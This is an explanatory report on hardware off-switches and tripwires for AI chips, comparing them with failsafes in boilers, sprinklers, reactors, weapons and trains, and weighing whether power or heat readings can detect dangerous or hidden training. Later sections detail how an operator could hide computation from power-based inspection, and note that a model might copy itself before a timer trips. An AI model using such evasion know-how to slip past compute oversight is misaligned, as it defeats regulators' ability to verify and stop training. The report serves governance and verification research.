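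Tamper-responsive devices already protect the keys that banks and governments use. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, has four levels of security. Abnormal temperatures and voltages can make a chip misbehave or expose its secrets, so a level 4 device must monitor both. If either leaves the normal range, the device must shut down or immediately erase its unprotected keys. At level 3, the manufacturer can instead show through testing that such conditions don't compromise the device.

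A level 4 device has a tripwire that treats an abnormal temperature as a possible attack, regardless of what the device is computing. The tripwire is active, since its sensors and the circuit that erases the keys need power.

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 certificates in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

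Accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off so much more heat. If the wall of the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling, all the heat has to pass through it:

temperature difference = heat flow per unit area × thickness ÷ conductivity

The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues gives the example of a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres behind a copper wall two centimetres thick. The chip would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the wall. A 1,200-watt chip of the same size would be 73°C hotter, so with coolant at 45°C it would reach at least 118°C, well above the temperatures at which current GPUs shut down. A wall two millimetres thick would reduce the difference to about 7°C but would presumably be easier to break through. Alternatively, a larger enclosure could contain its own coolant loop and pass the heat through a heat exchanger in the wall.

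Heat could also cause false trips. The 2024 report warns that hot GPUs may upset the calibration of the tamper sensors. If an enclosure's set point is badly chosen, a pump failure might trigger the tamper response, erasing the keys or even destroying a chip that would otherwise have recovered. Setting the tamper limit above the chip's own shutdown temperature would let the chip shut itself down first.

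Maintenance is also a problem, because GPUs fail often and a secure enclosure should ideally stay sealed permanently. If each enclosure held one chip, staff could replace faulty units as they do now. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside, and an attacker who opened it would gain access to every chip in the rack.

Where inspectors can visit, seals and cameras may be enough. They are cheaper and cannot destroy a chip by mistake, but they reveal tampering only after it happens and cannot stop a training run in progress.

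### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combine a secure enclosure with a processor that checks how the accelerator is used. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, commissioned a three-part report on them. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world that can see the data and instructions passing through. One way to build it would be as a replacement for the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster.

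Unlike a timer or a thermometer, the guarantee processor could respond to features of the computation. For example, it could enforce a limit on the total computation in a training run. Each processor would record how many operations went into an intermediate result and attach a signed receipt when it passed the result on. Adding up the receipts would give a total for the whole run, and the processors could stop the run at the limit. They could also require regular tests of the model's abilities and stop the training if the model scored too high.

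A flexHEG could also stop a chip for reasons unrelated to the training run, such as a missed update. The chip might have to install approved firmware every three months, for example, or stop working. An owner who disliked a new rule could still use the chip under the old one for up to three months.

Tampering could also stop a chip. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a tamper-response mechanism would erase the secrets inside and could also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The designers want to keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, an attacker might destroy a country's accelerators with a single message. The separation also means that a government could not use the mechanism as a remote kill switch.

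The tamper sensors need a battery for when the chip has no other power. In the 2024 design, a dead battery also triggers the tamper response. A memo on the same proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests a more extreme version, in which a powered circuit keeps an intensely hot-burning material from igniting. If the circuit lost power, the material would ignite and destroy the chip.

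Destroying a chip when its battery fails is fail-safe for anyone whose main concern is misuse, but it makes false trips permanent. If one battery in 10,000 failed each year, Meta's site would lose about eight GPUs a year, which is tolerable, but a faulty batch of batteries could destroy far more. Permanent destruction is optional in the 2025 report.

### Who would write the rules

The chip's owner or a group of states could have authority over a flexHEG. Its firmware would accept a new rule only if enough authorised parties had signed it. Requiring several states to agree would make it harder for one government to use the system against its rivals. The 2024 report also proposes letting owners who reject later rules return permanently to a basic one, such as a limit on cluster size.

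David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, originally imagined a device that would enforce agreed rules by itself, without reporting to anyone. He and his co-authors now think that early versions probably cannot do this. A chip that finds a weakness in a program cannot tell whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it. Developers also cannot yet define many kinds of AI safety precisely enough for a processor to check. A limit on computation is much easier to enforce, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model will be.

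Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. The 2024 report mentions work on a proof of concept made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 and not meant to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari still judged that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical".

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What sets it off | Needs power and logic? | How to undo it | Who has authority | Readiness |
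|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical timer | Nobody resets it in time | No | Reset it and reload a checkpoint | Whoever holds the key | An electrician could assemble one now |
| Petrie's off-switch | The usage allowance runs out | Yes, but losing power also stops the chip | Obtain new licences | The authoriser | Paper design |
| Memory throttle | An outside trigger or a detector on the chip | Yes | Lift the restriction | Whoever controls the trigger | Simulation |
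| Level 4 enclosure | Tampering, or abnormal temperature or voltage | Yes, usually with a battery | Reload the keys if the device survives | Nobody, once its maker has set the limits | On sale for cryptographic devices, but not for accelerators |
| FlexHEG | A broken rule, a missed update or tampering | Yes, with a battery | Comply or update; impossible after self-destruction | The owner, a regulator or a group of states | Design studies and early prototype work |

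Of the three mechanisms, only the timer is passive. Licence circuits and tamper switches can do more, but they depend on working logic and key management, and an error in either could stop thousands of healthy chips or let a dangerous run continue. The timer is also the only one an operator could install on today's clusters, because the others need a new kind of chip or enclosure.

In the incident at OpenAI on 20 September, a weekly timer, a licence lasting several days or a three-monthly update would almost certainly not have expired in the two and a half hours before staff stopped the run. Hour-long licences might have helped, but only if the authoriser had heard about the alert and refused to renew them.

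A memory throttle could have slowed the chips within microseconds of receiving its trigger, but the trigger would not have arrived if it had depended on the automatic step that failed that day.

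## Passive failsafe devices in boilers, reactors, buildings, weapons and trains

Nobody has yet relied on a chip with a built-in off-switch in an accident, so evidence about how physical shutdown devices behave over decades has to come from other industries, some of whose devices are about two centuries old. Failures there have often come from parts that decayed out of sight or from people bypassing devices they found inconvenient, and seldom from the physical principles.

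### Metal plugs that melt in boilers

When the water in a steam boiler runs low, the fire overheats metal that the water normally cools, and the weakened metal can burst. A fusible plug, which responds to this overheating, is a short brass or bronze tube filled with a soft metal, usually tin. It sits about an inch above the dangerous water level, with one end towards the fire and the other towards the water. Tin melts at 232°C. *An Investigation of Fusible Tin Boiler Plugs* (Burgess and Merica, 1915) gives the temperature in a boiler at 150 pounds per square inch as about 180°C, so the tin stays solid while the plug is under water. If the water drops below the plug, the tin melts and the steam blows it out, which warns the crew and releases some of the pressure.

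A chronology in Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, credits the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick with inventing the fusible plug in 1803. After a series of steamboat explosions, the US Treasury paid for experiments by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, which published its first results in 1836. The institute's committee found a problem with the alloys of lead, tin and bismuth that boilermakers often used. Part of the metal melted first and the steam squeezed it out, leaving the rest to melt only at a higher temperature than the maker had intended. The US government still began requiring the plug on merchant steam vessels in 1852. Farm Collector quotes the engineer William Rankine as writing in 1870, "Little confidence is now placed in this contrivance".

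A pure metal avoids this fault because it melts at a single temperature. From 1888, US rules required tin from Banka, which is naturally very pure. But on 11 May 1914, a boiler on the steamship *Jefferson* exploded and killed several people after its water ran low and its plug failed to melt. The Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, sawed the plug open and found only traces of tin. Most of the filling had become tin oxide, which melts above 1,600°C, so the boiler's steel would have melted first.

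Burgess and Merica then examined 1,050 plugs, about 100 of which had spent 4 to 12 months in boilers. None of the new plugs contained oxide, but seven of the used ones contained enough oxide or other crust to hold back the steam even after the remaining tin had melted. That failure rate of about 7 percent is bad for such a simple part, although inspectors had taken the used plugs out of service, so they may not have been typical.

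Zinc probably caused the damage in the *Jefferson*'s plug. Very little zinc dissolves in solid tin, and after long heating the zinc collects around the tin crystals. Boiler water can then corrode the zinc and attack the tin from inside. Four other plugs showed the same damage, one of them with only 0.3 percent zinc, and all five came from one manufacturer. Two such plugs in the same boiler would have given much less than twice the protection of one. Another dangerous plug had a crust made mostly of plaster of Paris, which somebody had probably used to stop a leak.

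The US Navy fitted no fusible plugs because it thought safety devices encouraged negligence. Burgess and Merica preferred purer tin, frequent inspection and regular replacement.

Rose's metal, the alloy that could cut off an overheating accelerator, contains the same three metals as many of the early plugs. Half-melted metal can distort under load, whether a spring is pulling on a link or steam is pressing on a plug. The links would also spend years in the heat, and fully testing a link melts it, so an operator would have to test a sample. If 7 percent of the links had gone bad, a random sample of 40 would include at least one bad link about 19 times in 20.

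### Sprinklers and the valve that feeds them

Each fire sprinkler head has a heat-sensitive element, usually a small glass bulb of liquid or a link held together with solder. In a fire, the liquid expands until the bulb bursts, or the solder melts, and water pressure pushes out the cap. A common activation temperature is 68°C. The element needs no electricity, although the water may come from an electric pump.

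How quickly it reacts depends on how fast it absorbs heat from the gas around it. Engineers summarise this in a number called the response time index:

time constant = response time index ÷ √(gas speed)

The time constant is roughly how long the element takes to close two thirds of the gap between its temperature and the gas's. A fast-response sprinkler head has a response time index of 50 or less. In gas at 150°C moving at one metre per second, an element with an index of 50 would warm from 20°C to 68°C in about 23 seconds, while one with an index of 130 would take a minute. These times are short enough for many fires in a room, but a chip without coolant can overheat sooner.

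Sprinklers have a far larger record than any other device here. They were present in about 53,000 US building fires a year in 2017–2021, according to VdS, a German fire-safety organisation. NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the National Fire Protection Association, reports that in 2015–2019 sprinklers operated in 92 percent of fires large enough to activate them, and controlled 96 percent of the fires in which they operated. Together, these rates mean that sprinklers failed to control about 12 percent of fires large enough to activate them.

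NFPA (2017) reports identical rates for 2010–2014. In those years the death rate per fire was 87 percent lower in buildings with sprinklers than in buildings without automatic extinguishing systems. Other features of the buildings may explain part of that difference, since a modern office with sprinklers probably also has better exits.

When sprinklers didn't operate, the most common reason was that someone had shut off the system before the fire, according to NFPA Journal (2012). The glass bulb may still burst in that case, but no water comes out. The article also reports that wet-pipe systems, which keep water in the pipes, operated effectively in 89 percent of fires, compared with 76 percent for dry-pipe systems, which hold air until a valve lets the water in. The extra valve is a likely cause of the difference, though the buildings also differ, because owners use dry pipes where water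 would freeze.

A wire connected around a thermal cut-out in a cluster disables it, much as a closed water valve disables a sprinkler system. Fire codes commonly require owners to lock the water valves open or monitor them electronically. An operator could similarly monitor a cut-out with an electronic circuit that reports a bypass but plays no part in the trip.

Sprinklers also act locally. Only one head operated in 77 percent of the fires where sprinklers operated, and no more than five did in 97 percent. This limits the harm from a false trip, because one faulty head wets only part of a room. A cut-out in each tray of a cluster would not limit the disruption in this way during training, when stopping a few accelerators can hold up thousands.

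### Rods, frozen salt and magnets in reactors

In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall under gravity and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, so a power failure shuts the reactor down. In other emergencies a protection system has to interrupt the current, so the IAEA puts such rods in category D.

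On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem plant in New Jersey correctly ordered a reactor shutdown, but both breakers feeding the control rods failed to interrupt the current. Operators shut the reactor down by hand about half a minute later. The automatic order had gone to an undervoltage release on each breaker, which should have opened the breaker when its coil lost power. The coils lost power, but the worn, poorly lubricated mechanisms stuck. The manual control also sent current to a shunt trip, which opened the breakers.

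After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants of this type send the automatic order to both devices. An undervoltage release trips if its wire is cut, but friction can keep it from tripping, so a safeguard that has to work in an AI cluster should have both devices, tested separately.

The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment (MSRE), which ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in the 1960s, was fueled by uranium dissolved in liquid salt at about 650°C. Its drainpipe had a freeze valve, a narrow section where a jet of cooling gas kept a plug of salt frozen. When the plug thawed, gravity carried the fuel into tanks where it could not sustain a chain reaction. Engineers have often described the valve as passive, since overheating or a loss of power would seem certain to melt the plug and drain the reactor.

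*A unique molten salt reactor feature*, a reliability study, concludes that the MSRE's freeze valve was not fully passive, because its plug could not thaw on demand or stay frozen during operation unless two supporting systems worked, and these had powered sensors, mechanical valves and other active parts. The study also warns that making a freeze valve thaw more reliably may make it more likely to thaw by accident. For the MSRE's design, though, the calculations showed that engineers could have made accidental thawing rarer with little effect on thawing when needed. Reducing missed trips commonly increases false trips, and vice versa, but a particular design may still have room to reduce one with little effect on the other.

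The reactor ran for the equivalent of 13,172 hours at full power, and Guymon (1973), in *MSRE Systems and Components Performance*, reports essentially no difficulty with its primary system during operation. After the final shutdown in December 1969, instruments indicated a leak at or near a freeze valve, though the valve's plug had not failed to melt. Rader (2017) attributes the leak to a crack in the pipe, caused by an on-site modification that stiffened the cooling-air housing and prevented the pipe from flexing. Radioactive xenon, iodine and krypton reached the surrounding cell.

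Japanese engineers are developing an electromagnetic latch that drops a control rod when a reactor's coolant gets too hot. The latch relies on the Curie point, the temperature at which a magnetic material loses its magnetism. JAEA's *Developing a Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS) for Sodium-Cooled Fast Reactors* (2025) gives this as about 660°C for the electromagnet. Above that temperature, the latch releases the rod without a sensor signal or human action. It also releases the rod if its current fails.

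The self-actuated shutdown system (SASS) has no accident record yet. Shimada, Kameyama and colleagues (2023), in *Study on performance evaluation of Self-Actuated Shutdown System (SASS)*, tested how its temperature responds in hot sodium. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, built a full-scale copy of the region around the magnet and measured how water flowed through it. The water slowed as it passed between the thin fins that help the magnet absorb heat quickly. The concern is that the magnet's temperature may lag behind the coolant's, just as a bimetal switch's temperature lags behind that of the cold plate it is mounted on.

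### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

Some reactors reduce their own power when they heat up, without relying on a control rod or a latch. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, produced 62.5 megawatts of heat from a uranium-alloy core in a pool of liquid sodium. On 3 April 1986 its operators removed the cooling twice, each time from full power and without an emergency shutdown, or scram. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes both tests.

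For the loss-of-flow test, the operators bypassed the scrams that a loss of pumping would normally trigger, then switched off the main sodium pumps. The pumps took about 95 seconds to coast to a stop. A small auxiliary pump ran on a battery, as it would if the whole plant lost power. The core temperature peaked after about 90 seconds, then fell as the reactor's power declined.

Planchon and colleagues had predicted that the hottest metal cladding around the fuel would reach up to 802°C, above the usual limit of 715°C for a foreseeable fault. The real peak was probably lower, because that figure included an allowance for uncertainty, and the coolant temperatures they measured near the top of the core agreed well with the prediction made without that allowance. Before exceeding the limit, the team had tested how long the fuel could survive by heating fuel in furnaces and running a test assembly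 hot until its cladding failed. In another full-power test, with the auxiliary pump off but the main pumps slowing over 300 seconds, the predicted peak was 672°C.

In the gentler loss-of-heat-removal test, the operators stopped the second sodium loop, which carried heat away to make steam, so nearly all the reactor's heat stayed in the pool. By the time the sodium entering the core had warmed by about 42°C, the chain reaction had shut down. The temperature at the top of the core never rose above its starting value. The normal scrams stayed ready throughout this test, and nothing triggered them.

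Power fell because hot materials expand. As the core and the structures around it grew, more neutrons escaped without splitting another atom. Physicists measure this effect as a change in reactivity, which is positive when the chain reaction grows and negative when it shrinks. A falling power level works against the shutdown, because the fuel cools and gives some reactivity back. The core therefore has to warm enough to cancel what it regains:

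warming needed = reactivity regained as power falls to zero ÷ reactivity lost per degree of warming

For EBR-II, the reactivity regained was 0.30 dollars, the standard unit, and each degree Celsius of warming at the inlet removed about 0.0072. Dividing the two gives 42°C, as in the test. (The paper prints 0.0022 per degree Celsius, but its own figure per degree Fahrenheit shows that this is a conversion error.)

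The metal fuel kept that temperature low because metal conducts heat well. It runs only moderately hotter than its coolant, so it adds little reactivity as it cools when the power drops. Uranium oxide, the fuel in most power reactors, conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter inside. It adds more reactivity as it cools, and the core has to get hotter to compensate.

Expansion protected EBR-II against lost cooling, but the protection had limits. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram. The engineers had upgraded the pump controls to slow the pumps more gradually, using energy stored in spinning machinery. A control rod moving out of the core could also have overwhelmed the effect of expansion, so they cut power to the motors that moved the rods. They also kept a special high-temperature scram ready.

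The team worked up to full power in stages. It ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at 16.7 percent of full power in May 1985, and compared the results with its predictions before attempting harder tests. An operator could usefully copy this approach by testing a thermal stop on one compute tray at low power, then on a rack, and only later on a whole hall.

### Whether a chip can reduce its own power

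A chip's power does not fall by itself in the same way when it heats up. Most of it follows a simple formula:

power = a × C × V² × f + V × leakage current

Here *a* is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, *C* is their capacitance (how much charge they store per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Temperature barely changes the first part if voltage and frequency stay fixed. The leakage current rises with temperature, so a hotter chip draws more power and heats up further, whereas EBR-II's feedback opposed the heating.

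The effect is usually small. Suppose leakage accounts for 150 watts of a 1,000-watt chip and doubles with every 25°C. One degree of warming then adds about 4 watts. If the cooling lets the chip warm by 0.04°C per watt, those 4 watts add another 0.17°C. Each further round adds less, so the one-degree rise settles at about 1.2°C. But if the cooling became about six times worse, each degree of warming would cause another, and the temperature would climb until throttling or the thermal trip stopped it.

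Heat can also slow transistors, though at low voltages it can make them faster. In a normal chip, slower transistors don't save power, because the clock sets the speed and a circuit too slow for it makes errors. A self-timed chip, in which each step starts when the previous one finishes, would slow down whenever its transistors did. However, hardly any commercial processors work this way, and the slowdown would be modest.

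A designer could try to add the missing feedback with the plastic resistor whose resistance jumps when it gets hot. The voltage regulators complicate this. They keep the chip's voltage steady, so when their own supply voltage sags they draw more current to deliver the same power. For a tray that needs 4,800 watts from a 50-volt supply, the greatest resistance that still allows full power is

50² ÷ (4 × 4,800) ≈ 0.13 ohms

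The chips could in principle run at full speed below that value, but above it the supply can no longer deliver the power, and the voltage collapses until the regulators switch off. The resistor would therefore shut the chips down abruptly, whereas EBR-II's expanding core reduced the reactor's power gradually.

Throttling is the closest thing existing chips have to a passive failsafe. It produces the right response, but it relies on sensors and logic, and no property of the silicon guarantees that response.

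### The weak link in nuclear weapons

Designers of US nuclear weapons have used a related idea since the 1970s. The hazard is an accident, such as an aircraft fire, that damages the safety parts but leaves the rest of the weapon able to work. Strong barriers keep stray electrical energy away from the parts that could start a detonation, but any barrier will fail in a fire that is hot enough and lasts long enough.

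The designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to work and that heat disables permanently. It fails at a lower temperature than the barriers, known as strong links, so the weapon should already be inoperable by the time a barrier gives way. Since every part will eventually fail, the design controls only the order in which they do.

No public record describes a weak link failing to disable a weapon in an accident. This is limited reassurance, because governments publish little about such events, and no American weapon produced an accidental nuclear explosion in the crashes and fires before the 1970s either. The known difficulty is that a fire on one side could heat a strong link well before the weak link, so designers have to make sure both are exposed to similar temperatures.

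In an accelerator, the same principle would mean that a part needed for computing fails before the part that checks permission to compute. If heat can make a licence circuit stick on "allow", a fusible part in the chip's power supply could be designed to melt at a temperature the licence circuit still tolerates. This would protect against accidental overheating and attackers who use heat, but not against an attacker who keeps the chip cool while tampering with it.

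### Air brakes and the dead-man pedal

Early air brakes on trains needed air pressure to work, so a burst hose left a train without brakes. In the 1870s George Westinghouse's automatic brake reversed this. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and every car has its own tank of compressed air. While the pressure in the pipe holds, the brakes stay off. If it drops, a valve in each car sends air from the tank to the brakes, so both halves stop if the train breaks in two.

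The brake still depends on air in the tanks and on a clear path along the pipe. In June 1988 the crew of a commuter train mistakenly closed a valve in the brake pipe, then released air from the brakes behind it to get the train moving again. The train's brakes mostly stopped working, and it ran into a stationary train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, killing 56 people.

A cluster could copy the design by running a loop of wire through every rack and keeping the breakers closed only while current flows through it. Cutting the loop anywhere would stop all the racks, but so would a loose connector. If each of a thousand connectors failed on average once a century, the loop would stop the whole site about ten times a year.

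A train driver can also fail, so a dead-man pedal applies the brakes if the driver collapses or leaves the controls. On 31 January 2003 the pedal failed to protect a train that had just left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. The train accelerated at full power to about 117 kilometres per hour on a curve where the speed limit was 60 and the train would overturn at about 110. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. *Waterfall*, the NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation, found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver.

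The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, and either too much or too little pressure would apply the brakes. The brakes should therefore have applied whether the driver's foot slipped off or the driver's body slumped forward. But the driver weighed about 118 kilograms, and in tests the legs of people over 110 kilograms could keep the pedal in the middle without effort. Investigators measured six pedals and found that each took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. The specifications included no minimum for the force needed to keep a pedal set.

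The railway had known of the problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988 an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer could not reproduce this at first, but conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Letters and risk assessments followed, but the railway did not change the pedal.

Some drivers were also deliberately defeating the pedal by wedging a flag stick between it and the desk. Investigators examined 29 randomly chosen cars and found matching wear marks in every one. In eight, somebody had added a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the pattern suggests that more than a few people were doing this.

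After the accident, the pedal system from the wrecked train passed its functional tests. Drivers had also tested their pedals every day. These checks showed that the basic mechanism worked, but not that it would respond to an unconscious driver. Similarly, testing a cluster's dead-man timer would show that the power goes off when the timer runs out. The timer might still never run out when the responsible people are absent, because a colleague resets it for them out of habit or someone has fitted a motor to turn the key. Inspectors would learn more by looking for signs of these workarounds than by only pressing the test button.

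Some other trains in New South Wales had a vigilance control, which applies the brakes unless the driver performs certain tasks or acknowledges a warning within a set time. A study for the official inquiry concluded that one would have prevented the Waterfall accident. The NSW Ministry of Transport cautions that the control cannot fully replace a pedal, because a train can reach a dangerous speed in less than one warning cycle. An equivalent for a cluster would prompt somebody at unpredictable times to respond at the switchboard. A stick or a motor could no longer defeat the control, but a tired employee could still respond without looking at anything.

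### The nearest equivalents in a cluster

All these devices respond to a condition that is part of the hazard or closely tied to it, such as hot boiler metal or a driver who has let go. The table matches each one with the most similar device an operator could fit to a cluster.

| Device | What sets it off | Nearest cluster equivalent | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusible plug | Low water lets the metal overheat | Fusible link on a cold plate | Throttling may keep the chip below the melting point |
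| Sprinkler head | Hot gas from a fire | Thermal cut-out in each tray | One head can control a fire, but one stopped tray can stall a whole training run |
| Falling control rods | Loss of current to the magnets | Rack breaker with an undervoltage release | Gravity keeps the rods in, but a motor may close the breaker again unless someone padlocks it |
| Freeze valve | A salt plug thaws and the fuel drains away | Working memory that goes blank without power | The model survives in a checkpoint |
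| Curie-point magnet | Coolant above about 660°C | Magnetic latch that opens a breaker when the coolant is too hot | Coolant may stay cool throughout a dangerous run |
| EBR-II's expanding core | The core itself warms up | Throttling | It needs sensors and logic, while the chip's own leakage adds heat |
| Weapon weak link | Heat from a fire | Power-supply part that melts before heat can damage the licence circuit | An attacker can keep the chip cool |
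| Automatic air brake | Loss of pressure in the pipe | Wire loop that keeps every rack's breaker closed | Racks with their own batteries keep running for a while |
| Dead-man pedal | The driver lets go or presses too hard | Timer that a person must reset | The pedal should act at once, but a timer may take days, and a model may have copied itself by then |

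## Whether heat or power can tell a dangerous training run from a safe one

A fusible plug works because the overheated metal that melts it is also what makes a boiler burst. A fuse or thermal cut-out in an AI cluster has no such connection with a dangerous model. The objection to using one as a tripwire runs as follows:

1. A passive tripwire responds to a physical quantity, such as temperature or current.
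2. In a boiler, that quantity is the hazard or is closely tied to it.
3. In AI, the hazard lies in what a model can do and how people use it.
4. Two training runs can draw the same power and give off the same heat even though one produces a much more dangerous model.

If all four are true, no set point will stop the dangerous runs and spare the safe ones. The argument does not apply to a dead-man timer, which responds to a person's absence.

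### A weather model and a hacking agent

Suppose two identical halls each contain 10,000 accelerators that draw 1.2 kilowatts apiece. One hall trains a model to forecast the weather, and the other trains an agent to break into computer networks. The two models have the same size and internal design. Each hall draws 12 megawatts and uses about 8.6 gigawatt-hours over a 30-day run. The fuses carry the same current and the cold plates reach the same temperature, so any passive device that stops one run will also stop the other.

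In practice, training on hacking exercises and training on weather data would draw slightly different amounts of power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that one arithmetic operation on an A100 GPU used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the numbers being multiplied. But there is no obvious reason for the hacking exercises to use more energy.

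A dangerous model and a safe one might also differ in design. *Energon* (2025) reports that each language model tested on an NVIDIA A40 GPU had its own pattern of power use, which depended on features such as its number of layers. A power recording might therefore distinguish two models with different designs, but a model's design does not determine whether it forecasts rain or attacks networks.

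The example is unusually favourable to the objection, because real weather models are typically much smaller than leading language models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats the size of a training run as a rough proxy for risk, and a very large run needs a lot of energy, so power use gives some information about danger. But a finished model can become more dangerous when someone gives it new tools or a little extra training, and neither step needs much power.

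Temperature is a worse signal than power. Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so a thermometer responds to the same changes as a power meter, but later, and its reading also depends on the coolant and the weather.

### Confirming that a cluster is off

Power draw is much better evidence of whether a cluster is running than of whether a training run is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could verify an emergency shutdown from outside a site by measuring its power draw, provided they know about any generators there. They also mention thermal imaging. If the operator unplugs only the AI chips, cameras or inspectors could confirm it.

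The condition about generators matters because a site on backup power can keep computing while drawing little from the grid, as happened in Virginia in July 2026. A thermal camera might still detect the site's heat.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that hundreds of thousands of AI chips use about as much power as a small city and need transmission lines that can carry it. It proposes that unusually high power use should prompt an inspection to find out what the site is doing.

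A chip that is on but idle is harder to check than one without power. Kimpson and colleagues measured idle A100s at 63 to 96 watts, depending on what the chip had been doing before. After allowing for errors in the readings, they estimated the spread at 41 watts. An operator could keep the true idle power low and use the difference for hidden work.

At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest energy use considered, 41 watts can power about 81 trillion operations per second. That is about a quarter of the A100's maximum for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. However, the operations that use this little energy only multiply zeros. In tests with part of a real language model, each operation used about five times as much energy, which would reduce the hidden work to about 5 percent of the maximum. An agreement to unplug chips is easier to check than an agreement to leave them idle because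 it leaves no such margin for hidden work.

### An energy budget for training

A regulator could limit the total energy of a training run instead of trying to recognise danger. The limit could be mechanical. Some old coin-operated electricity meters used the customer's current to turn a disc, and a switch cut the power when the prepaid energy ran out.

The energy limits the number of operations:

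operations = energy ÷ energy per operation

A US executive order temporarily required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. If a run of that size used 2 picojoules per operation, including memory, cooling and everything else, it would use 2 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 56 gigawatt-hours. Meta's 150-megawatt site would use that much in 15 days.

Now assume that new chips do 40 percent more operations per joule each year, and that better training methods halve the operations needed for a given level of ability each year. These rates are chosen only to illustrate the effect. After three years:

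- the same energy buys 1.4³, or about 2.7 times as many operations
- each operation contributes 2³, or 8 times as much to the model's ability
- the same energy budget therefore buys about 22 times as much effective training.

The regulator would have to cut the budget from 56 gigawatt-hours to about 2.5 to allow only the original amount of effective training. Meta's site would use that much energy in 17 hours. A passive device would keep enforcing the old limit until someone changed its setting. An operator could also divide one run among several sites, each within its own budget.

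Some energy savings don't require new chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that an extra operation on an A100 used 0.77 picojoules with 16-bit numbers but only 0.53 with 8-bit integers, so the chip could do about 45 percent more operations with the same energy. However, the team doubts that anyone could train a leading model from scratch with 8-bit integers.

### How much work a power reading can miss

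An inspector may want to know how many operations a cluster has done as well as how much energy it has used. Because the energy per operation varies, the same power reading can correspond to many different amounts of computing.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far a dishonest operator could exploit this. The operator declares some work, and the inspector accepts any energy total that the declared work could explain at its most expensive. The operator then does the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the remaining energy on hidden work:

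hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in their energy cost + spread in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

On the A100, a declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a spread of 1.09. If declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, this spread can hide other work equal to 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 90 percent of capacity. The spread in idle power can hide another 26 percent, for a total of 116 percent. The total can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work can use 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

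That is a worst case, and perhaps no real schedule achieves it. But in a test on an A100, the team hid work equal to up to 41 percent of capacity without exceeding the permitted energy.

An inspector with more information can reduce the worst case:

- Repeating the declared work on a trusted chip lowers it to 34 percent, but only if the inspector knows the operator's clock speed. No method of checking that speed is ready for use.
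- Assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model lowers it to about 7 percent.
- Knowing that the chip was never completely idle lowers it to about 6 percent.

The measurements come from one type of GPU and rely on the chip's own energy counter. The team does not claim that the percentages apply to a whole site. If they did, 6 percent of Meta's 83,000 GPUs would be about 5,000, enough for a substantial hidden project. A power meter alone is therefore a weak way to enforce a precise limit on computing, though it could rule out very large violations.

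### Telling training from inference

Power may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports that training and inference (running a finished model) can need similar amounts of power. They differ more in how their power use varies over time.

During inference, the chips only run the model forwards to make predictions. Training also requires them to work backwards from the errors and then update the model's internal numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update step was especially recognisable. It shows up as a brief dip in power, probably because memory speed limits it.

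Researchers clamped a coil around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU to measure its current, and made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program trained on recordings of some of the models could then classify recordings of the others.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the GPU's own readings of power, temperature, memory use and other quantities, taken once a second. They tested nine GPU models in 1,404 runs, including 421 that tried to disguise training. Their method needs no extra sensor, but the readings pass through software that a dishonest operator might control, so the method depends on new hardware protection against forged readings.

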